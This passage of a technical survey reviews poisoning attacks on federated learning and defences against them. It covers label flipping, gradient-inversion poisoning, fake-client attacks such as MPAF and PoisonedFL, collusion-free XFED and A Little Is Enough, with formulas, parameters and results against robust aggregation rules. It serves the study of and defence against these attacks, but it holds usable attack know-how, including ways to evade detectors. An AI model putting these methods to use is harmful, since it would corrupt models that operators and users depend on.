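The attacker builds very large datasets by pooling the clean data of all compromised clients, adding random noise to the inputs to create more examples, and flipping all the labels. The clients must collude, or one person must have access to all their data. Shejwalkar and colleagues used 20,000 flipped examples per compromised client for FEMNIST and 50,000 for CIFAR10, which is the size of the entire CIFAR10 training set.

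Giving compromised clients large amounts of data works against averaging but fails against Multi-Krum. In the FEMNIST test, the average honest client had 23.7 examples. Multi-Krum excluded most updates from compromised clients that had even slightly more than that, but selected most of them when those clients had about ten examples each. The attacker therefore tries subsets of the flipped data ranging from half to three times the honest average, draws ten at random for each size, and keeps the one that does the most damage. This requires simulating the server, so the attacker has to know the aggregation rule.

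### Capping the size of local datasets

It is unrealistic for one phone to hold 50,000 examples. Shejwalkar and colleagues put the practical limit for a compromised client at 100 times the number of examples an average honest client holds, because phones can process only so much data in a round and organisations could notice and remove oversized contributions. They tested compromised clients with 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 times the honest average, which was about 20 examples on FEMNIST and 50 on CIFAR10.

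Attack impact rose only slightly with the amount of data held by compromised clients. With at most 1% of clients compromised, it was negligible on both datasets, even when those clients held 1,000 times the average amount of data and the server used plain averaging. The paper left Multi-Krum out of this comparison because effective attacks on it use ordinary amounts of data. Its overall summary is more cautious about plain averaging, for which the effect depended on the dataset. The paper concludes that limiting local dataset size is a highly effective defence against untargeted data poisoning and needs few resources.

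The gradient formula explains why a limit should help. Peng and colleagues prove that in softmax regression no label can make the gradient of one example longer than $2\lVert x\rVert$. A client that takes $S$ training steps with learning rate $\gamma$ therefore cannot send an update longer than

$$2\gamma S \max_{x \in D_k}\lVert x\rVert$$

and $S$ is proportional to the number of examples. Limiting the examples limits the length of the update.

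The server can't see how much data a client holds, but the training software can still limit each client's training data by processing at most a fixed number of examples per round. A data poisoning attacker leaves that software intact and so is bound by the limit, which a model poisoning attacker would ignore. The limit also does little for a server that uses Multi-Krum, since the best attack there uses close to the average amount of data.

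Shejwalkar and colleagues also suggest a minimum size for clients' datasets, but the evidence for this is weaker. They varied the average number of examples per honest client on CIFAR10 by dividing the same data among different numbers of clients. The average was 50 with 1,000 clients and 10 with 5,000. The models were more accurate when clients had more data, but the attacks' impact showed no clear trend.

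### Equivalence in convex systems

An attacker who designs the inputs as well as the labels has more options than one who only flips labels. Even so, no data can produce certain updates, as in the $\max(x,y)$ example. A CIFAR10 image has 3,072 numbers, far fewer than a typical network has parameters. An attacker might still do serious damage with the updates that data can produce.

Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, prove that in one family of systems, data poisoning can steer the shared model wherever false gradients can. These are personalised systems, in which each client $k$ has a personal model $\phi_k$ as well as the shared model $\theta$. In the simplest case, training minimises

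$$\sum_k \mathcal{L}_k(\phi_k, D_k) + \lambda \sum_k \lVert \theta - \phi_k\rVert_2^2$$

The first sum fits each personal model to its owner's data. The second pulls the personal models and the shared model together, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly. A client's data can affect the shared model only through $\phi_k$, which appears in the gradient the client sends, $2\lambda(\theta-\phi_k)$.

Suppose that an attacker sends false gradients that settle on a fixed vector $g$ and bring the shared model to a target $\theta^*$. A client whose personal model was

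$$\phi = \theta^* - \frac{g}{2\lambda}$$

would send exactly $g$ at that point without any cheating. The attacker therefore only has to make the client learn $\phi$, which it will do if the attacker supplies many inputs with the labels that $\phi$ would give them. If the target is a model that gets everything wrong, the attack is untargeted.

The proof assumes convex losses (roughly, error surfaces with a single valley), a constant learning rate and false gradients that converge. It also assumes that a client with enough consistent data will learn the matching personal model whatever other clients supply, a property that Farhadkhani and colleagues call local PAC* learning. They show that linear and logistic regression have this property when each client's loss is a sum over its examples, so that a client with more data has more influence. The amount of data needed depends on the other clients'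 data and has no fixed maximum. The assumption would therefore no longer hold if dataset size were limited, so the theorem is compatible with the experiments that favour a limit.

By the theorem, a suitable dataset exists, but the attacker needs $g$ to find it. Farhadkhani and colleagues obtain $g$ with a counter-gradient attack. In each round, the attacker uses the last two versions of the shared model to recover the sum of the previous round's honest gradients, then sends the gradient that would bring the model closest to the target if the honest clients sent the same gradients again. Once the false gradients converge, the attacker can calculate $\phi$ and build the dataset. An attacker who never sees the shared model can't follow this procedure.

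They tested the attack on MNIST against ten honest clients with 6,000 images each. The target model read every 0 as a 1, every 1 as a 2 and so on, with 9 read as 0, so its accuracy was zero. Both the false gradients and a dataset of only 2,000 poisoned images succeeded. The attacker needed so few images because it generated random ones close to the point where the model assigns all labels equal probability, which are the most informative about the boundaries between classes, and labelled them with $\phi$. Such images are unlikely to look like digits, so anyone who inspected the data could probably spot them. The gradient attack failed when the penalty was $\lambda\lVert\theta-\phi_k\rVert_2$, without the square, because no client can then send a gradient longer than $\lambda$.

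*On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models* (2022) concludes that securing training against data poisoning is as hard as securing the aggregation of gradients. This follows for the regression models in the proof. The proof generally does not cover deep networks, because many parameter settings compute the same function, so data cannot single one out. Farhadkhani and colleagues extend the theory only to a network's last layer, with all earlier layers fixed. In that case, the attacker must also be able to construct inputs that the earlier layers convert into a chosen vector.

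### Turning false gradients into images

For whole networks, the evidence is experimental. Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024), in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, adapted a technique from privacy research in which an attacker uses a client's gradient to search for the training images that produced it. They started from a malicious gradient instead and searched for images that would produce something close to it. An exact match may not exist, because the malicious gradient, unlike the client's gradient in a privacy attack, was not computed from real images.

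The attacker repeats the following steps at every training iteration:

1. Read the current model and compute ordinary gradients on an auxiliary dataset, drawn from the same distribution as the real training data.
2. Use these to choose a malicious gradient.
3. Adjust a set of images and their labels until their average gradient is as close as possible to the malicious one, keeping every pixel within the valid range.
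4. Add the images to the current training batch.

Bouaziz and colleagues tried three malicious gradients. Gradient ascent reverses the direction of training, and the orthogonal attack turns it 90 degrees so that the model stops improving. "Little is Enough", a well-known model poisoning attack, shifts the average gradient by an amount small enough to look like normal variation.

In training on CIFAR10 with plain stochastic gradient descent and averaging, three of four runs of a convolutional network diverged when Little is Enough poisoned 1% of each batch, although all the images were valid. The other two attacks barely slowed training at that level. Against Multi-Krum with a tolerance of 10%, Little is Enough severely reduced accuracy when 5% of the batch was poisoned. Multi-Krum selected 91% of those poisoned images, compared with about 0.02% of the images made for gradient ascent. But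 the selected images did not always do damage, and Multi-Krum made the model more robust overall.

The attack largely failed against Adam, a common training method that rescales each step according to the size of recent gradients. The table shows the best validation accuracy under Adam and averaging. Without an attack, it was 67.1%.

| Attack | False gradients, 1% | Images, 1% | False gradients, 20% | Images, 20% |
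|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 10.0% | 66.4% | 10.0% | 61.2% |
| Orthogonal | 9.9% | 66.4% | 10.1% | 62.5% |
| Little is Enough | 10.2% | 66.3% | 10.2% | 62.1% |

Poisoning 1% of the batch with false gradients reduced the model to guessing, while poisoning it with images that imitated those gradients lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. At 20%, the images lowered accuracy by only about five or six points, but they delayed training considerably. Under gradient ascent, the model took 34 epochs instead of 4 to reach its best accuracy.

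Bouaziz and colleagues also restricted the images to close neighbours of real ones, which weakened the attack. The attack also worked on vision transformers, a newer type of image model that they trained with Adam, but it succeeded far less often and needed more poison. Early stopping (keeping the model from before its accuracy fell) limited the damage. Attack impact would therefore understate the harm some of these attacks do to an operator who keeps training.

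The attacker in these experiments doesn't see the honest batch but knows the current model, the training method and the aggregation rule, and can insert new data at every iteration. This is white-box online data poisoning, a threat model that Shejwalkar and colleagues discard. The table supports that decision for attackers who can falsify updates, since they should do that instead. An attacker who can't falsify updates, such as the hospital employee described earlier, could still use this attack.

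It is also uncertain how well the method would work in ordinary federated learning. Bouaziz and colleagues mixed poisoned images into the batches of a single learner, so each image acted like a client that sends one gradient. In FedAvg, a client's local model changes as it trains, so images that match the malicious gradient at the first step may no longer match it at the tenth. The attacker would have to plan for the whole sequence of steps, and the search for poisoned images already takes so much computation that Bouaziz and colleagues could not test larger models.

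### When averaging beats robust rules

Robust aggregation rules have to withstand updates of any size, but an attacker who only flips labels cannot produce them. Peng and colleagues show that robust rules can then do more harm than good. Their argument uses two distances from the average honest gradient. Let $\xi$ be the greatest distance of any honest client's gradient from this average, and $\Delta$ the greatest distance of any compromised client's gradient. If all clients take part and the compromised fraction is $\alpha$, the plain average of all gradients is

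$$(1-\alpha)\,\bar{g}_{\text{honest}} + \alpha\,\bar{g}_{\text{poisoned}}$$

so the attacker displaces it from $\bar{g}_{\text{honest}}$ by at most $\alpha\Delta$.

For a robust rule, the corresponding limit is $\rho\xi$, where $\rho$ depends on the rule and is at least the smaller of $\alpha/(1-2\alpha)$ and 1. Robust rules are valuable against arbitrary updates because this limit doesn't contain $\Delta$, but it grows with the differences among honest clients.

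These displacements persist throughout training. Peng and colleagues measure the remaining error by the squared length of the honest gradient, which would be zero at a perfect solution. It is of order $\alpha^2\Delta^2$ under averaging and $\rho^2\xi^2$ under a robust rule. They also prove that no method that treats all clients alike can guarantee an error below the order of

$$\alpha^2\min(\Delta^2,\xi^2)$$

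Averaging attains this limit, for any compromised fraction, whenever $\Delta$ is at most on the order of $\xi$. This means that flipping labels distorts a client's gradient by roughly no more than honest gradients already differ because of the clients' data. Peng and colleagues prove that this condition holds for softmax regression with non-negative inputs of similar size, such as pixel values, if each honest client has examples of only one class and no other honest client has that class.

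Such data can distort the result of a robust rule even without an attacker. Take ten clients that each hold images of one digit, and a new model that gives every digit a probability of 0.1. For a pixel with value 1 in all images, the client with the 3s would change the weight for "3" by +0.9, and the other nine would change it by −0.1 each. Averaging these changes leaves the weight as it is. A trimmed mean that removes one value from each end discards the +0.9 and returns −0.1. The same happens for every digit, because the rule discards the value from the only client with images of it.

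The theory compares upper limits on error, so it proves that averaging is safe under this condition but not that a particular robust rule must do worse. To show that robust rules can do worse, Peng and colleagues rely on experiments with ten clients, one of which flipped its labels statically or dynamically. Their dynamic version uses the actual shared model in each round instead of a surrogate, so the attacker is white-box and online. They compared averaging with four defences: the trimmed mean; FABA, which repeatedly discards the update furthest from the average; centred clipping, which shortens each update's distance from a reference point; and LFighter, which groups similar gradients and discards the groups that look like flipped labels.

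The experiments trained softmax regression and a small network on MNIST, and a convolutional network on CIFAR10. When each client held a single class, averaging was the most accurate method in all three, and the trimmed mean failed on both networks. No method matched the accuracy reached without an attack. Some loss was inevitable because the ten classes were divided among ten clients, so the compromised client held every example of one class and no correctly labelled example of that class remained.

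With IID data, averaging was clearly worse than the other methods for softmax regression, while on the two networks most methods stayed close to the accuracy without an attack. Peng and colleagues also varied how unevenly the data was divided, using a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to divide classes among simulated clients. A smaller parameter makes the shares more uneven. For the small network on MNIST, averaging was best at every flipping rate when the parameter was 0.01, and at 0.03 it was best unless the attacker flipped every label. Shejwalkar and colleagues divided CIFAR10 with a parameter of 1, which Peng and colleagues count as mildly non-IID. In Peng and colleagues' tests at that value, FABA and LFighter were the best methods for softmax regression, and averaging matched but did not beat them on the CIFAR10 network.

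The advantage of averaging also depends on the attacker changing only labels. Peng and colleagues proved a bound on $\Delta$ for softmax regression, but for neural networks they measured $\Delta$ only under their two label-flipping attacks. An attacker who also designs the images may push $\Delta$ above the measured values. In experiments by Bouaziz and colleagues, 1% of valid images was enough to make an averaged model diverge under plain gradient descent. An operator with very uneven data can therefore justify averaging against mislabelled examples, but would need other protection, such as a limit on the length of updates, against an attacker who can read the model and optimise the inputs.

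## What can an attacker do with false updates but no view of honest clients?

An attacker who writes updates directly is not limited to the updates that altered training data could produce. If the server uses plain averaging, an attacker who controls one client this way can ruin the model.

### One client against an average

Blanchard and colleagues prove that no linear aggregation rule tolerates a single arbitrary update. A linear rule has the form

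$$F(u_1,\dots,u_n)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda_i u_i$$

where the weights $\lambda_i$ are not zero. Suppose that client $n$ is compromised and the attacker wants the aggregate to equal some vector $U$. The client sends

$$u_n=\frac{1}{\lambda_n}\Big(U-\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\lambda_i u_i\Big)$$

The honest terms cancel and the server obtains exactly $U$. The proof also covers weighted averages, so weighting clients by how much data they have does not help. Setting $\lambda_n$ to zero would help, but the server would first have to identify the compromised client.

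For a plain average of ten clients, the false update that makes the average equal $U$ is $10U-(u_1+\dots+u_9)$, where $u_1,\dots,u_9$ are the honest clients' updates. If the nine honest clients each send 1.0 in some coordinate and the attacker wants the average to be −1.0, the compromised client sends −19.

The attacker needs the sum of the honest values to calculate −19. Without that sum, the compromised client could send $10U$, and the server would obtain $U+0.9\bar{u}$, where $\bar{u}$ is the honest average. If $U$ is about as long as an honest update, the error $0.9\bar{u}$ is nearly as large as the target, and the attacker has little control over the result. If $U$ is 100 times as long, the error is below 1% of the target.

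The attacker can therefore wreck the model just by sending a large enough update. If the compromised client sends −1,000, the average lies between −99.3 and −98.9 whether the honest clients send 0.8 or 1.2. *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2017) notes that one faulty participant can completely skew the average. An untargeted attacker doesn't care where the model ends up, so not seeing the honest updates barely hinders the attack under averaging, though robust aggregation rules make it harder.

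### Random noise and reversed updates

In the Gaussian attack, each compromised client draws its update at random:

$$u_k\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

The attacker chooses only $\sigma$, the standard deviation of the noise in each coordinate. The noise vector's length is about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of model parameters, so even a small $\sigma$ produces a long vector in a model with millions of parameters. Zhang and colleagues explain that the noise does more harm late in training because honest updates vary less as the model converges.

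Independent noise partly cancels within a round. If 20 of 100 clients each send independent noise, the average moves by about $0.045\sigma$ in each coordinate. If all 20 send the same random vector, it moves by about $0.2\sigma$. To do this, they need a shared random seed but no knowledge of the system.

In sign flipping, a compromised client trains honestly, obtains $\tilde{u}_k$, and sends it reversed and scaled:

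$$u_k=-\lambda\,\tilde{u}_k$$

With IID data, each honest update is roughly $\bar{u}$, and the average becomes

$$\frac{(n-m)-\lambda m}{n}\,\bar{u}$$

Training reverses only if $\lambda$ exceeds $(n-m)/m$, which is 4 when 20% of clients are compromised. With $\lambda=1$ and the same 20%, the step keeps its direction but shrinks to 60% of its length, so the attack only slows training.

Most robust rules work against both attacks. Norm bounding with a threshold near the honest length limits $\lambda$ to about 1. The median and the trimmed mean treat large values as extremes, whatever their size. Under Krum, a long noise vector lies far from the honest updates and even further from other clients' noise, so compromised clients can't be one another's near neighbours. A reversed update with a small $\lambda$ is harder to detect when the data are non-IID, because honest updates are also far apart.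 Zhang and colleagues conclude that Krum, Multi-Krum, the coordinate-wise median and RFA, a rule based on a geometric median, effectively mitigate both attacks, while basic outlier detection still allows notable damage.

### Fake clients that pull towards a bad model

Sign flipping requires real data, because the attacker needs an honest update to reverse. *MPAF* (Cao and Gong, 2022) considers an attacker who has no real data and instead registers fake clients, which the paper argues can be done cheaply with phone emulators. The attacker sees the shared model but doesn't know the aggregation rule, the server's learning rate or anyone's data. *Fake or Compromised?* (2024) places this attack at one end of a spectrum of attacks ordered by impact and cost, because it requires little knowledge and ability.

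Cao and Gong first describe two simple attacks for comparison. In one, the attacker sends scaled random noise. In the other, the history attack, the attacker uses the shared model's last step to estimate the next honest one and sends the scaled reverse, $-\lambda(\theta^t-\theta^{t-1})$. This is a form of sign flipping for clients without data.

Their own attack, MPAF, starts from a base model $\theta'$ with low accuracy, such as one with random parameters. In every round, each fake client sends

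$$u_k^t=\lambda(\theta'-\theta^t)$$

which points from the current shared model to the bad one. Cao and Gong set $\lambda$ to one million.

They tested the three attacks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small images of clothing) and Purchase (shopping records in 100 classes), with 1,000 honest clients. Their default of 10% fake clients is relative to the number of honest ones, so it means 100 fake clients, or a compromised fraction of 9.1%. Under plain averaging, ten fake clients were enough for each attack to reduce the model to guessing.

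MPAF did much more damage than the two simpler attacks when the server used the trimmed mean. On Purchase with 100 fake clients, MPAF lowered accuracy by 32 points, while the simpler attacks lowered it by at most 4. With 250 fake clients, the loss from MPAF rose to 49 points. MPAF had this effect even though the server in these tests knew the number of fake clients and removed exactly that many of the highest values and that many of the lowest.

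The trimmed mean fails here even though it discards every fake value. Suppose the values from 1,000 honest clients in one coordinate follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and 100 fake clients send hugely negative values. The server removes the 100 fake values from the bottom and 100 honest values from the top, so the average of the remaining 900 is about $0.2\sigma$ too low. The median would also fall, by about $0.13\sigma$. Making the fake values more extreme has no further effect, which fits Cao and Gong's finding that the damage levelled off once $\lambda$ was reasonably large.

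Limiting the length of updates did not restore accuracy to its unattacked level. On Fashion-MNIST, the trimmed mean reached 85% accuracy without an attack or a length limit. Under MPAF, its best accuracy with a length limit was 68%. Tighter limits narrowed the gap between the attacked and unattacked models, but mostly by making the unattacked model worse, since they also shortened honest updates.

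### Why inconsistent directions cancel

Cao and Gong suspected that the simpler attacks failed because they pushed the model in different directions in different rounds. They designed MPAF to avoid this by always aiming at the same base model, $\theta'$. The direction can still change, however, because once a parameter has passed its value in $\theta'$, the difference $\theta'-\theta^t$ changes sign and the fake clients push the parameter back.

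Xie, Fang and Gong (2024), in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, measured how often this happens using the flipping rate, the share of coordinates in which a false update has the opposite sign from the one in the previous round. On MNIST with the trimmed mean, the flipping rate was always above 35% for MPAF. For an attack by Fang and colleagues that uses the honest updates, it was about 10% for nearly the first 1,000 rounds, while the model's error was high. It rose above 40% in roughly the last 1,500 rounds, and the model ended up accurate.

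A simple calculation shows how much flipping could matter. Suppose that each round moves a parameter by one small step and that the direction reverses with probability $f$ from one round to the next. After many rounds $T$, the typical distance from the start is about

$$\sqrt{T\,\frac{1-f}{f}}$$

steps. With $T=1{,}000$, that is 43 steps at a flipping rate of 35% and 95 steps at 10%. Without flips it is 1,000. The calculation ignores the honest clients, who also pull the model back.

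An attack designed never to flip did far more damage, which is stronger evidence that flipping caused the model to recover than the measurements are. The measurements alone don't prove it, because honest updates also change direction more often as a model converges, and an attack that opposes them will flip with them.

### PoisonedFL: one direction throughout training

Xie and colleagues call this attack PoisonedFL. Before training, the attacker draws a random vector $s$ in which each entry is +1 or −1. In every round, every fake client pushes each parameter up or down according to its sign in $s$. This direction is unrelated to the learning task, but a model that moves far enough in a random direction loses what it has learned. Xie and colleagues confirmed this by moving an accurate Purchase model in a random direction until its accuracy was close to that of random guessing.

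The attacker adjusts only how hard to push. Let $q^t=\theta^t-\theta^{t-1}$ be the shared model's last step. It mixes honest and false contributions, so the attacker rescales the previous false update to the same length, subtracts it, and treats the remainder as an estimate of the honest part:

$$r^t=q^t-\frac{\lVert q^t\rVert}{\lVert u^{t-1}\rVert}\,u^{t-1}$$

Each fake client then sends

$$u^t=c^t\,\lVert q^t\rVert\;\frac{|r^t|}{\lVert r^t\rVert}\odot s$$

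where $|r^t|$ contains the absolute values of the entries and $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. The false update is therefore large in the coordinates where honest updates seem to be large, and its length is $c^t$ times that of the last step.

The factor $c^t$ starts at 8. This need not make the false updates conspicuous, because honest updates partly cancel when the server averages them, so the shared model's step is shorter than a typical client's update. The attacker checks whether the model's total movement over the past 50 rounds agrees in sign with $s$ in more coordinates than chance would explain, at a significance level of 1%. If it doesn't, the server has probably been filtering out the false updates, and the attacker multiplies $c^t$ by 0.7, but never lets it fall below 0.5. Models have so many parameters that the test can detect very slight agreement. With one million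 parameters, agreement in 50.12% of them is enough to pass.

Xie and colleagues tested PoisonedFL with 1,200 honest and 240 fake clients, so 16.7% of all clients were fake. The server drew 10% of clients in each round. They used MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, Purchase, CIFAR10 and FEMNIST, with plain averaging and eight defences. The table gives the final model's accuracy on CIFAR10 for some of these, where random guessing would give 10%.

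| Rule | No attack | Random noise | MPAF | PoisonedFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 66% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Norm bounding | 65% | 65% | 10% | 10% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 66% | 63% | 39% | 10% |
| Trimmed mean | 65% | 65% | 32% | 10% |
| Multi-Krum | 65% | 65% | 65% | 10% |
| FLTrust | 65% | 65% | 66% | 11% |

Noise works only against the average. MPAF also defeats norm bounding and harms the two coordinate-wise rules, but not the rules that compare whole updates. PoisonedFL defeats all six rules. Across all 45 combinations of dataset and rule, it raised the error by 15.8 to 90.7 points, and in 29 of them it left the model guessing or close to it. The smallest increase was on Purchase under FLAME, a defence that groups clients' local models by direction and drops suspicious groups. In most cases, PoisonedFL also beat attacks that see every honest update.

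When fake clients numbered 5% of the honest ones, the attack still broke every defence on CIFAR10 except Multi-Krum and FLAME. On Fashion-MNIST, its effect hardly changed as the share of clients the server selected per round varied from 1% to 100%.

Adjusting the length of false updates matters only against some rules. When Xie and colleagues fixed the scaling factor at 100,000 instead, the attack did about as well against norm bounding, the median and the trimmed mean, which limit or trim a large update but still let it affect the result. It did much worse against Multi-Krum, which drops such an update entirely. The supplement to the 2025 conference version of *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* reports that on the Purchase dataset, about 32% of adjusted updates got through Multi-Krum and 44% got through FLAME. FLTrust gave false updates about the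 same weight as honest ones. A filter that stops two thirds of the false updates can still fail if the rest all push the model in the same direction for thousands of rounds.

Fake updates that keep a constant direction can also be recognised. Xie and colleagues built a detector that counts how often the signs in each client's updates flip, and it identified the fake clients accurately. They then had each fake client reverse the signs of a randomly chosen share of its entries and shrink those entries to almost zero. When the share was about 8%, the detector found none of the fake clients and the attack still ruined the model. Random noise defeated a second detector, which flagged clients whose updates were too similar. The sign detector also works only if the same client takes part repeatedly, which is unlikely in a very large cross-device system.

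PoisonedFL is designed for cross-device systems that anyone can join. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that fake clients are harder to introduce when the participants are verified banks or hospitals.

### Attacks without collusion

The fake clients in PoisonedFL all need the same sign vector, the last false update and a record of how the shared model has changed. They can share these because one attacker runs them all. With 240 fake clients and 10% sampling, about 24 take part in each round, and together they receive every version of the model. MPAF needs much less coordination, because each client can compute its false update from just the current shared model and a base model that the attacker gives to every client in advance.

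Mouri and colleagues designed XFED for compromised clients that never communicate with each other, such as phones infected with the malware described earlier. Each client sees its own data, its own training code and the successive versions of the shared model. It does not see the aggregation rule or the updates of other clients, even compromised ones.

The client first trains honestly to obtain a local model $\tilde{\theta}_k$. It then submits

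$$\tilde{\theta}_k+\mu\psi,\qquad \psi=-\frac{\tilde{\theta}_k}{\lVert\tilde{\theta}_k\rVert}$$

where $\mu$ sets the size of the change. A second version takes the direction from the signs of the entries only, and it was usually weaker.

The formula follows the definitions in *XFED*, where "update" means the whole local model. Taken literally, the formula shrinks every parameter towards zero. But *XFED* also describes $\psi$ as a direction in gradient space, which would make more sense if the client reversed $\tilde{u}_k$, the change from training. The attack would then be sign flipping with $\lambda=\mu/\lVert\tilde{u}_k\rVert-1$.

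In both readings, the clients can push the model in similar directions without exchanging messages. The server sends them all the same model to start from, so their local models are nearly alike. This gives them some of the coordination they would otherwise get by colluding. Most of the experiments also used IID data, which makes their honest updates similar.

The client chooses $\mu$ from the shared model's past steps. For each coordinate, it calculates the median step and the median absolute deviation, a measure of spread that a few extreme values cannot distort. Then

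$$\mu=\lVert \mathrm{med}+\kappa\cdot\mathrm{mad}\rVert_2$$

with $\kappa=4$ in the main experiments. The aim is to go as far as possible without becoming an outlier. Mouri and colleagues argue that the size of the shared model's steps reflects how far honest updates normally spread, though they don't claim that the two are equal.

This calculation requires consecutive versions of the model, which are easy to get in a cross-silo system. In a cross-device system that samples 1% of clients per round, a client would take part in about 5 of 500 rounds, and rarely in two consecutive ones. Mouri and colleagues assume that the server sends the model to all clients in every round. Without that assumption, isolated clients would lack information that colluding clients could share with each other.

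The XFED experiments covered six datasets, mostly in cross-silo settings, with 20% of clients compromised. They measured attack impact using average accuracy over the last tenth of training rather than the highest accuracy in any round. The table shows this impact in points on Purchase with 100 clients and 500 rounds. FoolsGold is a defence that gives less weight to clients with similar updates.

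| Rule | Accuracy without attack | XFED | MPAF | PoisonedFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 74.8% | 67.5 | 65.0 | 72.2 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 72.1% | 36.3 | 16.8 | 35.7 |
| Trimmed mean | 73.8% | 43.4 | 24.2 | 43.0 |
| Multi-Krum | 74.5% | 17.5 | 3.5 | 4.7 |
| FLAME | 74.0% | 52.9 | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| FoolsGold | 74.2% | 56.0 | 3.6 | 3.0 |
| FLTrust | 74.0% | 8.8 | 4.0 | 3.2 |

XFED and PoisonedFL are about equally effective against the median and the trimmed mean. XFED does far more damage than PoisonedFL under FLAME and FoolsGold, both of which try to identify malicious clients. The FoolsGold result suggests that collusion makes attackers easier to detect, since fake clients that all send the same vector are easy to group. But FoolsGold was inconsistent. On CIFAR10, MPAF had an impact of 52.2 points against it, almost the same as XFED's 53.6. FLTrust was the most consistent defence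 against XFED.

PoisonedFL did much worse here than in Xie and colleagues' own tests, where its impact on Purchase was 62.5 points under Multi-Krum and 45.8 under FLTrust. Xie and colleagues trained for 6,000 or 10,000 rounds, which gives an attack whose effect accumulates more time to work. Training length can't be the whole explanation, because in a cross-device version of Mouri and colleagues' test, also with 500 rounds, PoisonedFL's impact was 41.4 points under Multi-Krum but only 3.6 under FLTrust. Mouri and colleagues attribute PoisonedFL's weakness to its sensitivity to parameter choices and say that it doesn't carry over well to cross-silo systems. XFED's lead also shrank in the cross-device test, where its impact under Multi-Krum was 40.2 points, below PoisonedFL's 41.4 and MPAF's 45.2.

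XFED shows that collusion is a separate capability from knowledge of the model or control of the update. PoisonedFL's attacker coordinates its clients without any real data, while XFED's clients have real data and work alone, so neither attacker can do everything the other can. The experiments don't measure how much collusion helps, because XFED also differs from the other attacks in the direction and scaling of its updates. Measuring that would require running the same attack twice, once with the compromised clients pooling their data and observations and once with each working alone.

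## How does an attacker use the honest clients' updates without knowing the defence?

Honest updates differ because clients train on different examples, and a robust rule has to tolerate those differences. An attacker who knows how widely the honest updates vary can craft a false update that falls within that range. The attacker then doesn't need to know which rule the server uses, since a rule strict enough to reject the false update would probably reject many honest ones too.

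A false update can lie far from the honest average and still be closer to the honest updates than they typically are to one another. Let $S^2$ be the variance of the honest updates, summed over all $d$ coordinates. The squared distance between two honest updates is typically about $2S^2$. A false update at distance $r$ from the honest average $\bar{u}$ is at a squared distance of about $S^2+r^2$ from an honest one, which is smaller when $r<S$. Honest clients also deviate from the average in different directions, so their deviations largely cancel, while the compromised clients can all deviate in the same harmful direction.

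Five well-known attacks work this way. In each of them, every compromised client sends the same vector

$$u' = \bar{u} + \gamma p$$

where $p$ is a direction and $\gamma$ a scale. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) presents the first two in roughly this form, and the other three fit it as well. In the table, $\sigma$ is the vector of the honest updates' standard deviations.

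| Attack | Direction $p$ | Scale $\gamma$ | Distance from $\bar{u}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Little Is Enough | $-\sigma$ | A number $z$, often between 0.3 and 1.5 | $zS$ |
| Inner product manipulation | $-\bar{u}$ | $1+\varepsilon$ | $(1+\varepsilon)\lVert\bar{u}\rVert$ |
| Min-Max | One of three choices | Limited by the largest distance between two honest updates | Roughly $S$ |
| Min-Sum | One of three choices | Limited by the honest update with the largest total squared distance to the rest | That of the furthest honest update |
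| Mimic | $u_i-\bar{u}$ for one honest client $i$ | 1 | That of client $i$ |

### Estimating what honest clients send

The attacker needs $\bar{u}$ and, for some attacks, the standard deviations. An attacker who reads every honest update before the round closes can compute both exactly. In *A Little Is Enough*, Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019) showed that the compromised clients' own clean updates can be enough, and presented their attack as the first on distributed learning that doesn't require knowing everyone's data. In *Manipulating the Byzantine*, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr say the attack assumes complete knowledge of the honest updates, which is true of some later experiments but not of the original.

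If 12 of 50 clients are compromised and the data are IID, the formula given earlier implies that the attacker's estimate of the mean differs from the honest average by about $0.33\sigma$ in each coordinate. A standard deviation estimated from 12 values is typically off by about a fifth. The error in the mean is as large as the shift that A Little Is Enough prescribes for this case, but it harms the attack less than its size suggests, because much of it changes sign from round to round and cancels, while the shift is always in the same direction.

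With non-IID data, the error in the attacker's estimate persists. If the compromised clients all come from one region, for example, their estimate of the average is wrong in the same way every round. Their updates may also resemble one another more than those of the whole population do, in which case the attacker underestimates the spread and makes the attack weaker than it could be. But non-IID data widen the true spread, so larger malicious changes can go undetected. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, call A Little Is Enough and inner product manipulation much stronger on non-IID data, but they gave the compromised clients access to the entire dataset. Their experiments therefore don't show how much the attacks would weaken if the attacker had to estimate the spread from the compromised clients' data alone.

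Having to estimate the honest clients' updates can determine whether an attack succeeds. Shejwalkar's dissertation reports an experiment on FEMNIST, whose data are non-IID, with 20% of clients compromised and DnC, the spectral filter, as the defence. DnC mitigated every attack that relied on estimates, but couldn't withstand attacks that used the honest clients' actual updates. The experiment covered only one dataset and one defence, so estimation may weaken attacks less elsewhere.

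### A Little Is Enough

Baruch and colleagues set out to capture the median. Among 50 updates, 26 form a majority. With 12 compromised clients, the attacker needs 14 of the 38 honest values in a coordinate to lie further out than the false one, which leaves 24 on the other side. If honest values follow a normal distribution with cumulative distribution function $\Phi$, the attacker can find the right distance from

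$$z = \max\left\{z : \Phi(z) < \frac{n-\lfloor n/2+1\rfloor}{n-m}\right\}$$

Here the bound is $24/38=0.632$, so $z$ is about 0.34. Every compromised client then sends $\bar{u}_j - z\sigma_j$ in each coordinate $j$. (Baruch and colleagues add $z\sigma_j$ instead of subtracting it, which makes no difference to the argument.)

For example, the honest values for one coordinate might have a mean of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 1, while the compromised clients send −0.14. If at least 14 honest values are lower than that, the median is −0.14 and the parameter moves in the wrong direction. The plain average would be 0.12, which is too small but has the correct sign.

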